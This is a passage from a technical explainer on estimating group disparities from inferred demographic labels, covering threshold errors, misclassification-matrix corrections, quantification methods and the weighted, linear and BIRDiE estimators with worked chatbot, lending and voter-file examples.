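The error formula explains the pattern for Black applicants. A 90% threshold labels people as Black only if they live in tracts that are more than 90% Black. It misses Black applicants in more mixed areas, who had higher approval rates, and this lowers the average approval rate of the group labeled Black. White applicants wrongly labeled Black raise that average, because White applicants tended to have higher approval rates than their Black neighbors. As the threshold rises, fewer people are wrongly labeled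 Black and more Black applicants are missed, so the downward effect outweighs the upward one.

The 50% threshold did better in this experiment because two errors happened to offset each other more closely. An auditor without recorded race cannot know whether they will do so elsewhere, so the result does not show that 50% is the best threshold. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, whose neighborhoods are more mixed, the estimated gap with White applicants could be too large or too small.

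Auditors can recalculate the gap at several thresholds, and if the result changes substantially, they should not rely on any one of them. Agreement between thresholds is weaker evidence that the result is accurate, because different thresholds can produce the same labels and therefore the same error. This happened with thresholds of 50% and 75% when Chen and colleagues simulated a city with three neighborhoods in which the advantaged group's share was 20%, 50% and 80%.

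BISG uses surnames as well as addresses, so its labels depend less on place than the ones in this experiment. Chen and colleagues nevertheless think that differences between places are the main reason earlier studies found that BISG exaggerates disparities, but they did not test BISG. Results from other studies vary. Xin and colleagues cite research on lending in which inferred race led to underestimates. In their own study of car-insurance premiums, the labels overstated the gap for Black voters and understated it for Hispanic voters.

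### Miscounted groups

An audit may also need to report how many people a problem affects, and inferred labels can make that count wrong too. Suppose 100 users each have a 30% probability of belonging to A. About 30 of them do, but if each user is labeled with their most probable group, none is labeled A. This method tends to undercount minorities because few people have proxies that make a minority group the most probable one.

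Chasalow and colleagues used BISG on Florida's voter file and found that labeling each voter with their most probable group overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2 points. Averaging the probabilities instead understated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8 points.

*Addressing discretization-induced bias in demographic prediction* (Dong, Schein and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial voter file with self-reports from 6.4 million North Carolina voters and found larger errors. About 1.45 million of these voters had reported being Black, but the vendor labeled 28.2% fewer as Black. The paper attributes 16.3 percentage points of this shortfall to the vendor's probabilities of being Black, which were too low on average, and the other 11.9 to labeling each voter with the most probable group.

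For Asian voters, the two errors had opposite signs. Using the probabilities alone would have overcounted them by 10.8%, but labeling lowered the count by 30.9 percentage points, leaving an undercount of about 20%. Improving calibration alone would therefore have made the count less accurate.

A stricter threshold can make individual labels more accurate but group counts less accurate. In a preprint of the same work, *Addressing Discretization-Induced Bias in Demographic Prediction* (2024), a threshold of 80% left 32% of the North Carolina voters without a label. Among the rest, 93% of labels were correct, compared with 84% when every voter was assigned their most probable group. But the errors in the groups' shares added up to 35 percentage points with the threshold, compared with 15 without it.

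The undercount also varies by place. Dong and colleagues found that inferred labels overstated the White share of mostly White counties, so correctly labeled minority voters come disproportionately from areas where their group is large. The same selection caused the error in the mortgage experiment.

To correct this, Dong and colleagues assign labels jointly, so that each group's total matches the sum of its probabilities. This barely reduced accuracy in North Carolina and gave less biased estimates of voter turnout than the usual labels. But correct totals do not guarantee a correct disparity. In the chatbot example, the classifier misses 600 users in A and wrongly adds 700 others, so it labels 3,100 users as A when the true number is 3,000. The total is off by only 3%, but the apparent gap is 31% too small.

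### Why more data makes the interval worse

Auditors usually report a 95% confidence interval, which should contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. The usual formula allows for chance variation in the sample but not for wrong labels.

Kurbucz ran a simulation 400 times with four groups, 8,000 people and perfectly calibrated probabilities. Regressing the outcome on the probabilities gave intervals that contained the true value 95% of the time. Labeling each person with their most probable group made the intervals 39% narrower, and they contained the true value 1% of the time. Rounding the probabilities to steps of 20 points gave intervals that contained it 91% of the time, and labeling only people with a probability above 60% gave intervals that contained it 53% of the time. These figures are for the least precisely estimated comparison between groups. When everyone was labeled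 with their most probable group, the intervals still contained the true value only 1% to 6% of the time as Kurbucz varied how uncertain the probabilities were and how much they overlapped with the control variables.

The intervals are narrower because labels are more extreme than probabilities. A regression that uses labels treats a person with a 55% probability of belonging to a group as a certain member, which makes the groups look more distinct and the estimate more precise than they are.

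The chatbot example shows why a larger sample does not help. Suppose the auditor draws random samples from a much larger service with the same failure rates and the same nondifferential labeling errors. The apparent gap is centered on 6.9 points at every sample size. With ν for the bias divided by the standard error, and Φ for the cumulative normal distribution, the chance that the interval contains the true value is

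Φ(1.96 − ν) − Φ(−1.96 − ν).

The bias is 3.1 points however many users the auditor samples, while the standard error falls with the square root of their number.

| Users sampled | Standard error | Typical 95% interval | Chance of containing the true 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.5 points | 0.0 to 13.7 | 85% |
| 2,000 | 1.7 points | 3.4 to 10.3 | 57% |
| 10,000 | 0.8 points | 5.3 to 8.4 | 2% |
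| 100,000 | 0.2 points | 6.4 to 7.4 | 0% |

With 500 users, the interval is centered on the wrong value but is often wide enough to include the true one, while with 100,000 users it is too narrow to do so. Farahat found the same problem in the LinkedIn data, where the estimated pay gap between remote and on-site jobs was nearly 40% too small. In 200 resamples of the full size, the usual 95% interval never contained the corrected figure.

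## Correcting group rates with known error rates

If the errors are nondifferential, an auditor who knows the misclassification matrix can correct for the mixing of groups that shrinks the measured gap. The corrected estimate is less precise than the uncorrected one, and its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the matrix.

### The matrix correction

In the chatbot example, write N(A) and N(B) for the true numbers of users in each group. The matrix determines how many users receive each label:

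labeled A: 3,100 = 0.8 × N(A) + 0.1 × N(B)

labeled B: 6,900 = 0.2 × N(A) + 0.9 × N(B).

In matrix form, the observed counts equal M times the true counts, where M has rows (0.8, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.9). M is the earlier table of error rates turned on its side, so that each column describes one true group. To solve for the true counts, the auditor multiplies the observed counts by the inverse of M, which means dividing by its determinant, 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.7:

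N(A) = (0.9 × 3,100 − 0.1 × 6,900) / 0.7 = 3,000

N(B) = (0.8 × 6,900 − 0.2 × 3,100) / 0.7 = 7,000.

Under nondifferential error the same matrix applies to the users who received failed answers, 550 of them labeled A and 750 labeled B. Write F(A) and F(B) for the true numbers of failures:

F(A) = (0.9 × 550 − 0.1 × 750) / 0.7 = 600

F(B) = (0.8 × 750 − 0.2 × 550) / 0.7 = 700.

Dividing failures by users gives rates of 20% and 10%, so the correction recovers the true gap of 10 points, compared with 6.9 points from the labels alone. If the errors are differential, users with failed answers need a separate matrix, and using this one for them gives a wrong result.

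The correction in effect counts each user labeled A as 1.29 members of A and −0.29 members of B. These weights have no meaning for an individual user, and the correction does not identify which users are mislabeled. The same method applies to more than two groups, using a matrix with one row and one column per group.

Bross described the bias that misclassification causes in a proportion in *Misclassification in 2 × 2 Tables* (1954), and Selén (1986) published formulas for subpopulation means and totals, according to Li and colleagues. Walter and Irwig reviewed such methods for epidemiologists in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (1988). Kuha and Skinner covered the subject in *Categorical data analysis and misclassification* (1997), in a volume on survey quality. Few analysts seem to have used these methods in the early decades. In *The neglected problem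 of measurement error in categorical data* (1985), Schwartz complained that the vast majority of statistical analyses ignored measurement error entirely.

Outcomes can also be misclassified, for instance when an automated grader decides which answers failed. Gulen, Bearman and Johnson give a simpler rule for this case, which they credit to Rubin and co-workers. The apparent difference between two groups' rates equals the true difference multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates. A grader that fails 5% of good answers and passes 10% of bad ones would shrink the chatbot's gap from 10 points to 8.5, regardless of the groups' sizes. If users are mislabeled as well, the auditor would have to correct for both kinds of error, which together would reduce the gap to 5.8 points if they are nondifferential and unrelated to each other.

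### What the correction costs in precision

Let a be the share of A's members labeled A (80%) and b the share of B's members labeled A (10%). With two groups, the matrix's determinant, D, is a − b. If the classifier labeled the same share of each group A, D would be zero, the labels would carry no information about the groups, and the matrix would have no inverse. As D approaches zero, small chance variations in the counts produce large changes in the corrected rates.

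When the matrix is known exactly, the standard error of the corrected gap is approximately

standard error of the apparent gap / [1 − c(A) − c(B)],

where the denominator is the attenuation factor, 0.69 in the example. For a random sample of 10,000 users from a much larger service, the standard error therefore rises from 0.8 points to 1.1. With recorded groups it would also be 0.8, but centered on the right answer. The corrected estimate is about as precise as one from 5,100 users who had reported their group. Auditing every user would not remove all of this uncertainty. In a service with exactly 10,000 users, chance in who gets the wrong label would still leave a standard error of 0.8 points.

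Errors in the matrix itself can do more damage. With two groups, the corrected rate for A depends on b but not on a:

μ̂(A) = [(1 − b) × 550 − b × 750] / [(1 − b) × 3,100 − b × 6,900].

The table shows what happens if the auditor assumes the wrong value of b and keeps a at 80%. The corrected rate for B stays at 10%.

| Assumed b | Corrected size of A | Corrected failure rate for A | Corrected gap |
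|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,875 | 17.7% | 7.7 points |
| 5% | 3,467 | 18.7% | 8.7 points |
| 10% (true) | 3,000 | 20.0% | 10.0 points |
| 15% | 2,462 | 22.2% | 12.2 points |
| 20% | 1,833 | 26.4% | 16.4 points |
| 30% | 200 | 160% | 150 points |

A failure rate of 160% is impossible, and above 31% the corrected size of A turns negative. Results like these mean that the matrix does not fit the data or that the sample is too small. One remedy is to choose the group shares between 0 and 1 whose implied label counts come closest to the observed ones. *Quantifying Query Fairness Under Unawareness* (Jaenich, Moreo and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for search results. The method always gives a possible answer, but it can hide a bad matrix, so an auditor who uses it should also report the unconstrained result.

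Mistakes about *a* matter much less here because B is the larger group, so a small error in B's rate moves many people into or out of A. Assuming that *a* is 70% or 90% instead of 80% would change the gap to 10.8 or 9.5 points.

Usually the auditor estimates a and b from a validation sample. If it contains m(A) members of A and m(B) members of B, this adds approximately

(δ / D)² × { [N(B) / N(A)]² × b(1 − b) / m(B) + [N(A) / N(B)]² × a(1 − a) / m(A) }

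to the variance of the corrected gap. With 200 members of each group, the standard error for a sample of 10,000 users rises from 1.1 to 1.4 points. If A made up 5% of users instead of 30%, uncertainty about b alone would contribute nearly 6 points. Both terms are multiplied by δ, so if there is no true gap, a moderately wrong matrix does not create one.

These formulas are unreliable when the corrected size of a group could plausibly be near zero. A bootstrap is safer:

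1. Draw a new sample of users, with replacement, from the audited users and their labels and outcomes.
2. Draw a new validation sample in the same way and recalculate the matrix from it.
3. Correct the gap, and repeat a few thousand times.
4. Report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Step 2 is essential because a bootstrap that keeps the matrix fixed treats the estimated error rates as exact. Survey statisticians call this design double sampling, in which everyone gets a cheap measurement and some people also get an expensive, error-free one. Tzavidis and Lin, in *Estimating from Cross-sectional Categorical Data Subject to Misclassification and Double Sampling*, also discuss likelihood methods for combining the two measurements.

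### Estimating the damage to an official statistic

Statistical agencies often want to know how far misclassification has distorted a figure before they decide whether to publish it. For a total, such as the number of failures in group A, Li and colleagues give the bias as

b × T(B) − (1 − a) × T(A),

where T(A) and T(B) are the true totals. In the chatbot example this is 0.1 × 700 − 0.2 × 600 = −50, which is why the labels show 550 failures in A instead of 600.

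The formula requires the true totals, which are unknown. Substituting the observed totals of 750 and 550 gives a bias of −35. Subtracting biases estimated this way from all the counts gives a gap of about 9 points, which is better than 6.9 but still too small. The ordinary bootstrap for this problem has the same flaw, because it adds new errors to labels that already contain errors.

Li and colleagues avoid this by modeling the true classes. They assume that the numerical variable, such as a company's turnover, follows a different distribution in each class, and that each distribution is a mixture of bell curves. An algorithm estimates each unit's probability of belonging to each class from its label and its turnover, then uses these probabilities to re-estimate the distributions and the misclassification matrix. It repeats these two steps until the estimates stop changing. They then draw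 plausible true classes from the final probabilities, add errors according to the estimated matrix, and measure how much the statistic changes.

The simulations testing the method used populations of 2,000 units, with 60%, 75% or 90% of each class labeled correctly, and a checked sample of 100 units to start the algorithm. In one setting, the true totals were 1,800 for the smaller class and 21,000 for the other, so labeling 60% of each class correctly raised the smaller class's expected total to 9,480. Overall, the new method estimated the bias most accurately, followed by a method that adds extra errors and extrapolates back to none, and then by the ordinary bootstrap. All three estimated the bias in the total well when 90% of both classes were labeled correctly.

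A case study used turnover data from Dutch businesses, with labeling errors added deliberately. It compared 3,076 restaurants with 6,993 beauty businesses, and 642 taxi firms with 1,067 cleaning firms. The new method was again the most accurate in most settings, including the comparison of taxi and cleaning firms, which had similar turnover.

The method can estimate the matrix without any checked labels by using differences in the outcome between the classes. With a yes-or-no outcome such as a failed answer, however, the data consist of four counts with a known total, or three independent numbers, while there are five unknowns: the size of group A, two failure rates and two error rates. An auditor therefore needs a validation sample. A numerical outcome such as response time provides more information, but Li and colleagues found that without a checked sample the method performed poorly when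 the two classes had the same mean and many labels were wrong. An auditor cannot rule out equal means in advance, because that would assume the disparity the audit is meant to test for.

### Estimating group shares directly

Machine-learning researchers have developed the same correction under the name quantification, which means estimating a group's share of a set of people without trying to label each person correctly. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (Fabris, Esuli and colleagues, 2021) applies it to disparities. The method splits people by outcome, estimates the group's share of each part, and converts the shares into rates with Bayes' rule. In the chatbot example, 46.2% of the users with failed answers belong to A, 13% of all users received a failed answer, and 30% of all users belong to A, so A's failure rate is 0.462 × 0.13 / 0.30 = 20%.

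The simplest quantification method that corrects for labeling errors is the two-group matrix correction in another form:

true share = (share labeled A − b) / (a − b).

Of the users with failed answers, 42.3% are labeled A, and (0.423 − 0.1) / 0.7 = 46.2%.

Quantification methods usually assume prior probability shift, which means that the group's share may differ between the validation sample and the users under audit, but the proxies have the same distribution within each group, so the error rates stay the same. A related method, which Fabris and colleagues call SLD after its inventors, averages the group probabilities to estimate the group's share, adjusts every probability to that base rate, and repeats both steps until the share stops changing.

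Fabris and colleagues tested these methods on three datasets: Adult (incomes in a US survey), COMPAS (criminal defendants in Florida) and CreditCard (customers of a Taiwanese bank). They trained a model to predict income, reoffending or default, then estimated its disparity by sex or, for COMPAS, by race. In one experiment, they changed the group's share among people with a given prediction, so the sample with recorded groups no longer resembled the people being audited. In another, the sample and the people being audited came from the same population, and the sample ranged from 1,000 people upward. The table gives the average error in the estimated disparity, in percentage points.

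| Method | Adult, shifted | Adult, same | COMPAS, shifted | COMPAS, same | CreditCard, shifted | CreditCard, same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting labels | 38.2 | 12.0 | 54.1 | 35.3 | 34.5 | 17.7 |
| Matrix correction | 10.3 | 8.3 | 49.5 | 38.1 | 34.1 | 33.7 |
| Averaging probabilities | 29.9 | 1.2 | 33.7 | 3.0 | 32.5 | 1.6 |
| SLD | 5.5 | 2.5 | 16.9 | 13.5 | 19.0 | 5.3 |
| Group shares copied from the recorded sample | 39.7 | 1.3 | 34.9 | 2.9 | 33.4 | 1.6 |

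The shifts were extreme. On Adult, the true disparity was about 30 points in the recorded sample but ranged from −70 to 90 points among the people under audit. The matrix correction removed most of the error on Adult but almost none on CreditCard, where the available information predicts the group less well. Without a shift, the correction did worse than raw labels on COMPAS and CreditCard because the error rates were estimated from too few people. In another experiment with a skewed recorded sample of 1,000, some of its estimates for Adult reached −100 and +100 points, the most extreme values possible.

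The last row shows that a large enough recorded sample from the right population makes it unnecessary to infer demographics. The correction is more useful when that sample is small and the classifier is good. In the chatbot example, an auditor using only 200 recorded members of each group would estimate the gap with a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 when using them to correct the labels of 10,000 users. But the estimate from the recorded users alone does not depend on the assumption of nondifferential error.

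Fabris and colleagues estimated separate corrections for people with positive and negative predictions, so the error rates did not have to be the same for both. Using a single correction for everyone could make estimates of the group's share less accurate than estimates from the raw labels. This is a serious risk for audits that infer the group from the same information the model uses, as Fabris and colleagues did.

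Quantification also offers some protection against misuse. A probability-based version of the matrix correction greatly improved estimates of group shares but left individual labels as unreliable as before. The protection is limited because the auditor still needs a classifier that could label individuals.

### Search results and other selected subsets

Jaenich and colleagues studied each group's share of the top results in search rankings. Error rates measured on a general collection of documents may be wrong for the results of a particular query, because the search engine selects documents relevant to that query. For example, a classifier might recognize articles about women well overall but poorly among articles about engineers.

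Their solution is to run the same query on a separate pool of labeled documents and estimate the correction from the top results there. They tested it with 97 queries on 6.5 million Wikipedia articles, half labeled and half unlabeled, and inferred the geographic location, gender and age of each article's topic. They measured fairness by how far the mix of groups near the top of the ranking departed from a target mix.

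With 10,000 labeled documents in the pool, the best method reduced the average error in this measure by 38% for location, 46% for gender and 25% for age of topic, compared with counting labels. This method uses the full distribution of the classifier's probabilities in each group instead of a matrix of error rates. A probability-based matrix correction was slightly better than counting labels for gender but much worse for age of topic. Enlarging the pool to more than 3 million documents did not much improve the estimated group shares from either method, so matching the documents to the query seems to matter more than collecting many of them.

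The same problem can arise without a search engine. If a chatbot's operator audits only coding questions, it should measure the error rates on validated users who ask coding questions, especially if it infers users' groups from their messages.

### Noise added for privacy

Sometimes the error rates are known exactly because someone added the errors on purpose. In randomized response, each respondent uses a random device to decide whether to answer truthfully, so no single answer reveals the person's group. Li and colleagues also mention data confidentiality, where a data holder changes some recorded categories at random before releasing them.

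Suppose the chatbot asks users for their group through a program that reports the true answer with probability 70%. Otherwise, the program ignores the answer and reports A one third of the time and B two thirds of the time. A member of A is then reported as A with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 80%, and a member of B is reported as A with probability 0.3 × 1/3 = 10%. These probabilities match the classifier's, so the same matrix correction applies. The auditor needs no validation sample because the program's design sets the probabilities, and the errors are nondifferential because the program's random choices don't depend on whether the chatbot's answers failed.

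The determinant equals the probability of reporting the true answer, so more privacy means less precision. If the program reported the true answer only 30% of the time, the standard error for 10,000 users would rise from 1.1 points to 2.6, and the auditor would need about five times as many users to bring it back to 1.1.

The guarantee covers only the program's noise, whose error rates the auditor knows exactly. Users who distrust the program may give a false answer or none at all, and those who have received many failed answers may be more likely to do so. The auditor does not know how often this happens.

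### Using error rates from another population

An auditor without a validation sample may want to use error rates that a vendor or researcher measured elsewhere. The misclassification matrix is more likely to hold for the auditor's users than the share of labels that are correct, because that share changes with group sizes.

A matrix of error rates measured in one population is valid for another if members of each group have the same distribution of proxies in both. This is plausible for surnames when the service attracts a cross-section of each group. It is less plausible for methods that use addresses, because their error rates differ between neighborhoods. A matrix measured across a whole state may therefore be wrong for a service with mainly suburban users.

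Suppose the chatbot's classifier labels 5% of B's members as A in cities and 15% elsewhere. The vendor tested it on equal numbers of B members from cities and elsewhere and reported an error rate of 10%, but 80% of the chatbot's B users live outside cities, so the true rate for them is 13%. If failures are equally common in both places, the gap estimated from the labels alone would be 6.4 points. Correcting it with the vendor's matrix would give 9.1 points, which is much closer to the true gap of 10 even though the matrix is wrong for these users.

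It would also imply that the chatbot has 3,300 users in A. If the operator knows from outside sources that the number is 3,000, the discrepancy suggests that the matrix does not fit. The auditor can use the known total to correct the matrix. If 3,310 users are labeled A, and we assume that a is 80%, then 3,310 = 0.8 × 3,000 + b × 7,000, so b = 13%.

A matching total is weaker evidence that the matrix is right, because two errors can cancel. If the classifier really recognized 70% of A and mislabeled 14.3% of B, it would label 3,100 users as A, and the vendor's matrix would still give the correct total of 3,000. But the gap corrected with that matrix would be 8 points instead of the true 10.

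## Estimating disparities from group probabilities

An auditor who has a calibrated group probability for every user can estimate a disparity without assigning anyone to a group. The weighted and linear estimators both do this, but they rely on different independence assumptions, and one can produce a gap twice as large as the other's on the same data.

In the chatbot example, each of the 3,100 users labeled A has a 77.4% probability of belonging to A, and each of the 6,900 labeled B has an 8.7% probability of belonging to A. If inference error is nondifferential, 550 of the users labeled A and 750 of those labeled B received failed answers.

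### The weighted estimator

Chen and colleagues proposed the weighted estimator as an alternative to thresholding. It counts each user partly in each group. With pᵢ for user i's probability of belonging to A,

weighted average for A = Σ pᵢ Yᵢ / Σ pᵢ

weighted average for B = Σ (1 − pᵢ) Yᵢ / Σ (1 − pᵢ).

For the chatbot, this gives

A: (0.774 × 550 + 0.087 × 750) / 3,000 = 16.4%

B: (0.226 × 550 + 0.913 × 750) / 7,000 = 11.6%.

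The weighted estimate of the gap is 4.8 points, less than half the true gap of 10 points and smaller even than the 6.9 points estimated from the labels. The weights are right on average, but they do not depend on whether the answer failed. Of the 550 users labeled A who received failed answers, 480 (87%) belong to A, but the estimator assigns only 77% of those failures to A.

To derive the error, let G equal 1 for members of A and 0 for members of B. The true average for A is E[GY] / P(A), and the weighted estimator puts p in place of G. The difference is

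weighted average for A − μ(A) = E[(p − G)Y] / P(A) = −E[Cov(G, Y | Z)] / P(A),

where Cov(G, Y | Z) is the covariance of group and outcome among users with the same proxies Z. The error for B has the opposite sign and P(B) in the denominator. Subtracting one from the other gives

weighted gap = δ − E[Cov(G, Y | Z)] / [P(A) × P(B)].

Among users with the same proxies, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the two groups' failure rates. In the example, the covariance is 0.774 × 0.226 × 0.10 = 0.0175 for users labeled A and 0.0079 for users labeled B. The average over all users is 0.0109, and dividing it by 0.3 × 0.7 gives an error of 5.2 points.

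The weighted gap is therefore too small if members of A fail more often than members of B who have the same proxies. McCartan and colleagues give the example of a lender that approves Black applicants less often than White applicants at every combination of surname and location. The weighted gap can also be too large. In the earlier example where the lender favored the disadvantaged group within each neighborhood, it would be 18 points instead of the true 10.

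### The linear estimator

The linear estimator is the slope from regressing the outcome on the group probability:

linear gap = Σ (pᵢ − p̄)(Yᵢ − Ȳ) / Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²,

where the bars denote averages over all users. The chatbot's users have only two different probabilities, so the regression line passes through the failure rates of the two sets of users. Its slope is (17.7% − 10.9%) / (0.774 − 0.087), or 10 points. The line reaches 20% at a probability of 1, where a user certainly belongs to A, and 10% at a probability of 0.

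The covariance of outcome and probability has two parts, one due to the difference between the groups and one due to differences within them:

Cov(Y, p) = δ × Cov(G, p) + E[Cov(Y, p | G)].

If the probabilities are calibrated, Cov(G, p) equals Var(p), the variance of the probabilities. Dividing by Var(p) then gives

linear gap = δ + E[Cov(Y, p | G)] / Var(p).

Elzayn, Black and colleagues (2023) prove this formula and the one for the weighted estimator in *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics with Probabilistic Protected Features*. The error term is zero under the exclusion restriction, because the probability then carries no information about the outcome within a true group. If members of the same group fail more often when their probability of belonging to A is higher, the linear gap is too large.

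The table compares the estimators in two versions of the chatbot example. The true gap is 10 points in both.

| Estimator | Failure depends only on the true group | Failure depends only on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholded | 6.9 points | 14.3 points |
| Weighted | 4.8 points | 10.0 points |
| Linear | 10.0 points | 20.8 points |

The linear estimator also depends on how far apart the probabilities are. Overconfident probabilities of 95% and 5% would reduce the slope to 7.6 points. The vendor's scores of 90% and 20% from the earlier calibration example would give 9.8 points, because both are too high by nearly the same amount, so the distance between them is almost right.

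### Why the two estimates differ

With two groups and calibrated probabilities, the weighted gap equals Cov(Y, p) / [P(A) × P(B)] and the linear gap equals Cov(Y, p) / Var(p). Their ratio is therefore

weighted gap / linear gap = Var(p) / [P(A) × P(B)].

For the chatbot, this ratio is 0.101 / 0.21 = 0.48. The variance of the probabilities reaches P(A) × P(B) only if every probability is 0 or 1, meaning that prediction is perfect. Otherwise the weighted gap is closer to zero than the linear one, unless Cov(Y, p) is zero, in which case both gaps are zero. This is the two-group case of the theorem by McCartan and colleagues on when the estimators agree.

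Collecting more data does not make the two estimates converge. In a random sample of 10,000 users from a much larger service, the weighted gap would have a standard error of about 0.5 points and a typical 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.9. The linear gap would have a standard error of about 1.1 points and a typical 95% interval of 7.8 to 12.2. An analyst cannot tell from the outcomes and probabilities alone which interval to believe, although under some conditions the true gap lies between the two estimates.

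### Several groups and control variables

With more than two groups, the auditor regresses the outcome on all the group probabilities except one, and the omitted group becomes the baseline. Kurbucz adds control variables by predicting both the outcome and the probabilities from the controls, then regressing the outcome residuals on the probability residuals. This assumes that the gaps between groups are the same at every value of the controls. It also requires the probabilities to vary among people with the same control values. Kurbucz's study of voter turnout used surnames alone because probabilities based partly on address would vary little within a neighborhood.

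The outcome in that study was the number of November general elections in which a person voted from 2016 to 2024. Based on self-reported race, Hispanic voters were 0.551 standard deviations below White voters in the same precinct, and the linear estimate was 0.520. For Asian voters, the gap was 0.525 and the linear estimate was 0.524. For Black voters, the gap was 0.076 and the linear estimate was only 0.011, which is worse than the 0.040 from labeling each voter with their most probable group. A proxy can therefore estimate large gaps well and still miss most of a small one. Kurbucz attributes the remaining errors to the national surname list, which is not exactly calibrated for a single county.

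### BIRDiE

McCartan and colleagues developed Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation (BIRDiE), which applies the idea behind the linear estimator within each area. BIRDiE uses surname as an instrument, a variable that is related to a person's group and meets the exclusion restriction.

Under that assumption, the following equation holds for every surname s in an area:

P(Y = 1 | s) = Σ₉ P(Y = 1 | g) × P(g | s),

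where the sum runs over the groups g. The left side is the outcome rate among people with that surname, which the auditor can observe. BISG supplies P(g | s) for the area. The only unknowns are the groups' outcome rates. If the chatbot's two labels were two surnames in one area, the equations would be

17.7% = 0.774 μ(A) + 0.226 μ(B)

10.9% = 0.087 μ(A) + 0.913 μ(B),

and the solution would be 20% and 10%. Each additional surname adds an equation but no new unknowns, so the great variety of surnames is an advantage.

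The equations have a unique solution only if they meet a rank condition. In the matrix of probabilities, with one row per surname and one column per group, no column may be a linear combination of the others. If two groups in an area had the same mix of surnames, for example, their columns would be proportional, and the data would determine only an average of the two groups' rates. The condition also requires that a single set of group rates fit every surname's equation. Surnames that barely distinguish two groups may satisfy the condition, but the estimates will then be very imprecise.

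In a real sample, chance prevents the equations from fitting exactly. Least squares finds the closest solution for each area, and the auditor then averages each group's rates according to where its members live. McCartan and colleagues prove that this is unbiased under their assumptions, but in an area with few people it can produce impossible rates, such as −20% or 130%. BIRDiE avoids this by fitting a probability model, usually with the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm:

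1. Start with everyone's BISG probabilities and a guess at each group's outcome rate.
2. Update each person's probabilities with Bayes' rule. Multiply each group's BISG probability by the chance that a member of the group has this person's outcome, then scale the results to add up to 100%.
3. Recalculate each group's outcome rate, weighting people by their updated probabilities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the rates stop changing.

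In the chatbot example, suppose the algorithm starts from the weighted rates of 16.4% and 11.6%. For a user labeled A who received a failed answer, the probability of belonging to A rises from 77.4% to 82.9%. The recalculated gap is 7.4 points, and it grows to 8.7 in the next round and approaches 10 with further rounds. By then, the probability of belonging to A is 87.3% for users labeled A with a failed answer and 75.3% for those without one, which matches the true shares.

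Applying the weighted estimator to these final probabilities gives the same result as BIRDiE. The updated probabilities take the outcome into account, which removes the covariance that caused the weighted estimator's error. But they rely on the exclusion restriction. If failure depended only on the label, the algorithm would converge to rates of 27.6% and 6.8%, and nothing in its output would show that they were wrong.

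The analyst also has to choose how outcome rates may vary between areas. McCartan and colleagues describe one model with the same rates everywhere, one with separate rates for each area, and a mixed-effects model that pulls the estimates for small areas toward the overall pattern. In an early version of their study, the slowest model they tested took 23 seconds on a laptop with a million voters. The EM algorithm does not produce standard errors, so the analyst has to get them by simulation or bootstrapping.

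### How BIRDiE performed

McCartan and colleagues tested the method on North Carolina voters. They used BISG probabilities based on surname and county to estimate the difference between the shares of Black and White voters registered as Democrats.

| Method | Black-White gap in Democratic registration |
|---|---|
| Self-reported race | 54.6 points |
| Weighted estimator | 16.8 points |
| Most probable group | 26.5 points |
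| BIRDiE, mixed-effects model | 48.8 points |

BIRDiE removed about 85% of the weighted estimator's error. Plain least squares also did much better than weighting or labeling, though its estimates varied more. In the early version of the study, which used smaller areas, updating the BISG probabilities with party registration raised the share of voters whose most probable group was correct from 79.6% to 82.9%.

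Party registration suits BIRDiE unusually well because it differs greatly by race and probably depends very little on surname among voters of the same race. The remaining error of 5.8 points is small relative to the gap of 54.6 points, but an error of that size would make an audit useless if the true gap were 5 points.

McCartan and colleagues also applied BIRDiE to 17 million US tax returns for 2019. They estimated that 10.6% of White filers, 6.5% of Black filers, 4.6% of Hispanic filers and about 12% of Asian filers claimed the home mortgage interest deduction. The tax authority has no record of race to check these figures against. Chasalow and colleagues have since used BIRDiE to estimate disparities from their list-powered probabilities.

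### A simpler version for credit approval

Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race*, offer lenders an alternative that needs no Bayesian model. They regress approvals on all the race probabilities without a constant term, so each coefficient estimates a group's approval rate. Their maximum-likelihood version chooses the rates between 0 and 100% that make the observed approvals most likely. All three work at Stratyfy, a company, and one also has a university post.

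Both versions need calibrated probabilities and the exclusion restriction. With BISG, the restriction covers neighborhood as well as surname, so Fisher and colleagues also test probabilities based on surname alone. For these, the restriction has to hold only for surname, but they separate the groups less well.

One attempt to improve calibration adjusts the racial mix that BISG starts from. Hispanic people make up 45.1% of the Los Angeles area's population in the census data used, but only 17.4% of its mortgage applicants. Weighting the population by applicants' incomes lowers the Hispanic share to 26.0%, which is closer to the applicant share. But it also lowers the Asian and Pacific Islander share from 16.8% to 15.9%, which is further from the group's 31.4% share of applicants.

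They tested the methods on 54,248 mortgage applications from 2023 that recorded the applicant's race. The public data contain no names, so they drew each applicant's surname at random from the census distribution for that person's race, and repeated this 10,000 times. Black applicants' approval rate was 86.9% of White applicants' rate. The typical error in this ratio was 10.6 percentage points for the weighted estimator with the unadjusted mix and 2.2 for regression with the income-adjusted mix. Maximum likelihood and the simplest BIRDiE model gave nearly the same results as regression.

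Both the estimator and the racial mix changed in this comparison, so the improvement is not due to regression alone. The income-adjusted mix gave better results than the applicants' actual racial mix, which suggests that some errors canceled out. The researchers drew surnames at random given race, so the surnames met the exclusion restriction by construction, and the test provides little evidence about whether real surnames would meet it.

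Surname-only probabilities did worse than BISG in this test, partly because the simulation varied surnames while keeping locations fixed. Fisher and colleagues recommend checking the condition number of the probability matrix, which measures how much small changes in the outcomes can change the estimated rates. The condition number was 6 to 10 for BISG and 19 to 36 for surnames alone.

In a separate simulation with five areas, one area affected approval directly. An effect of about 30 percentage points was enough to make regression less accurate than weighting or labeling. Errors can be far larger when the groups are less distinct. In the lending example where the weighted gap was 18 points, the linear gap would be 115 points, because neighborhood is the only proxy and has a large direct effect on approval.

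### When the auditor knows everything the model sees

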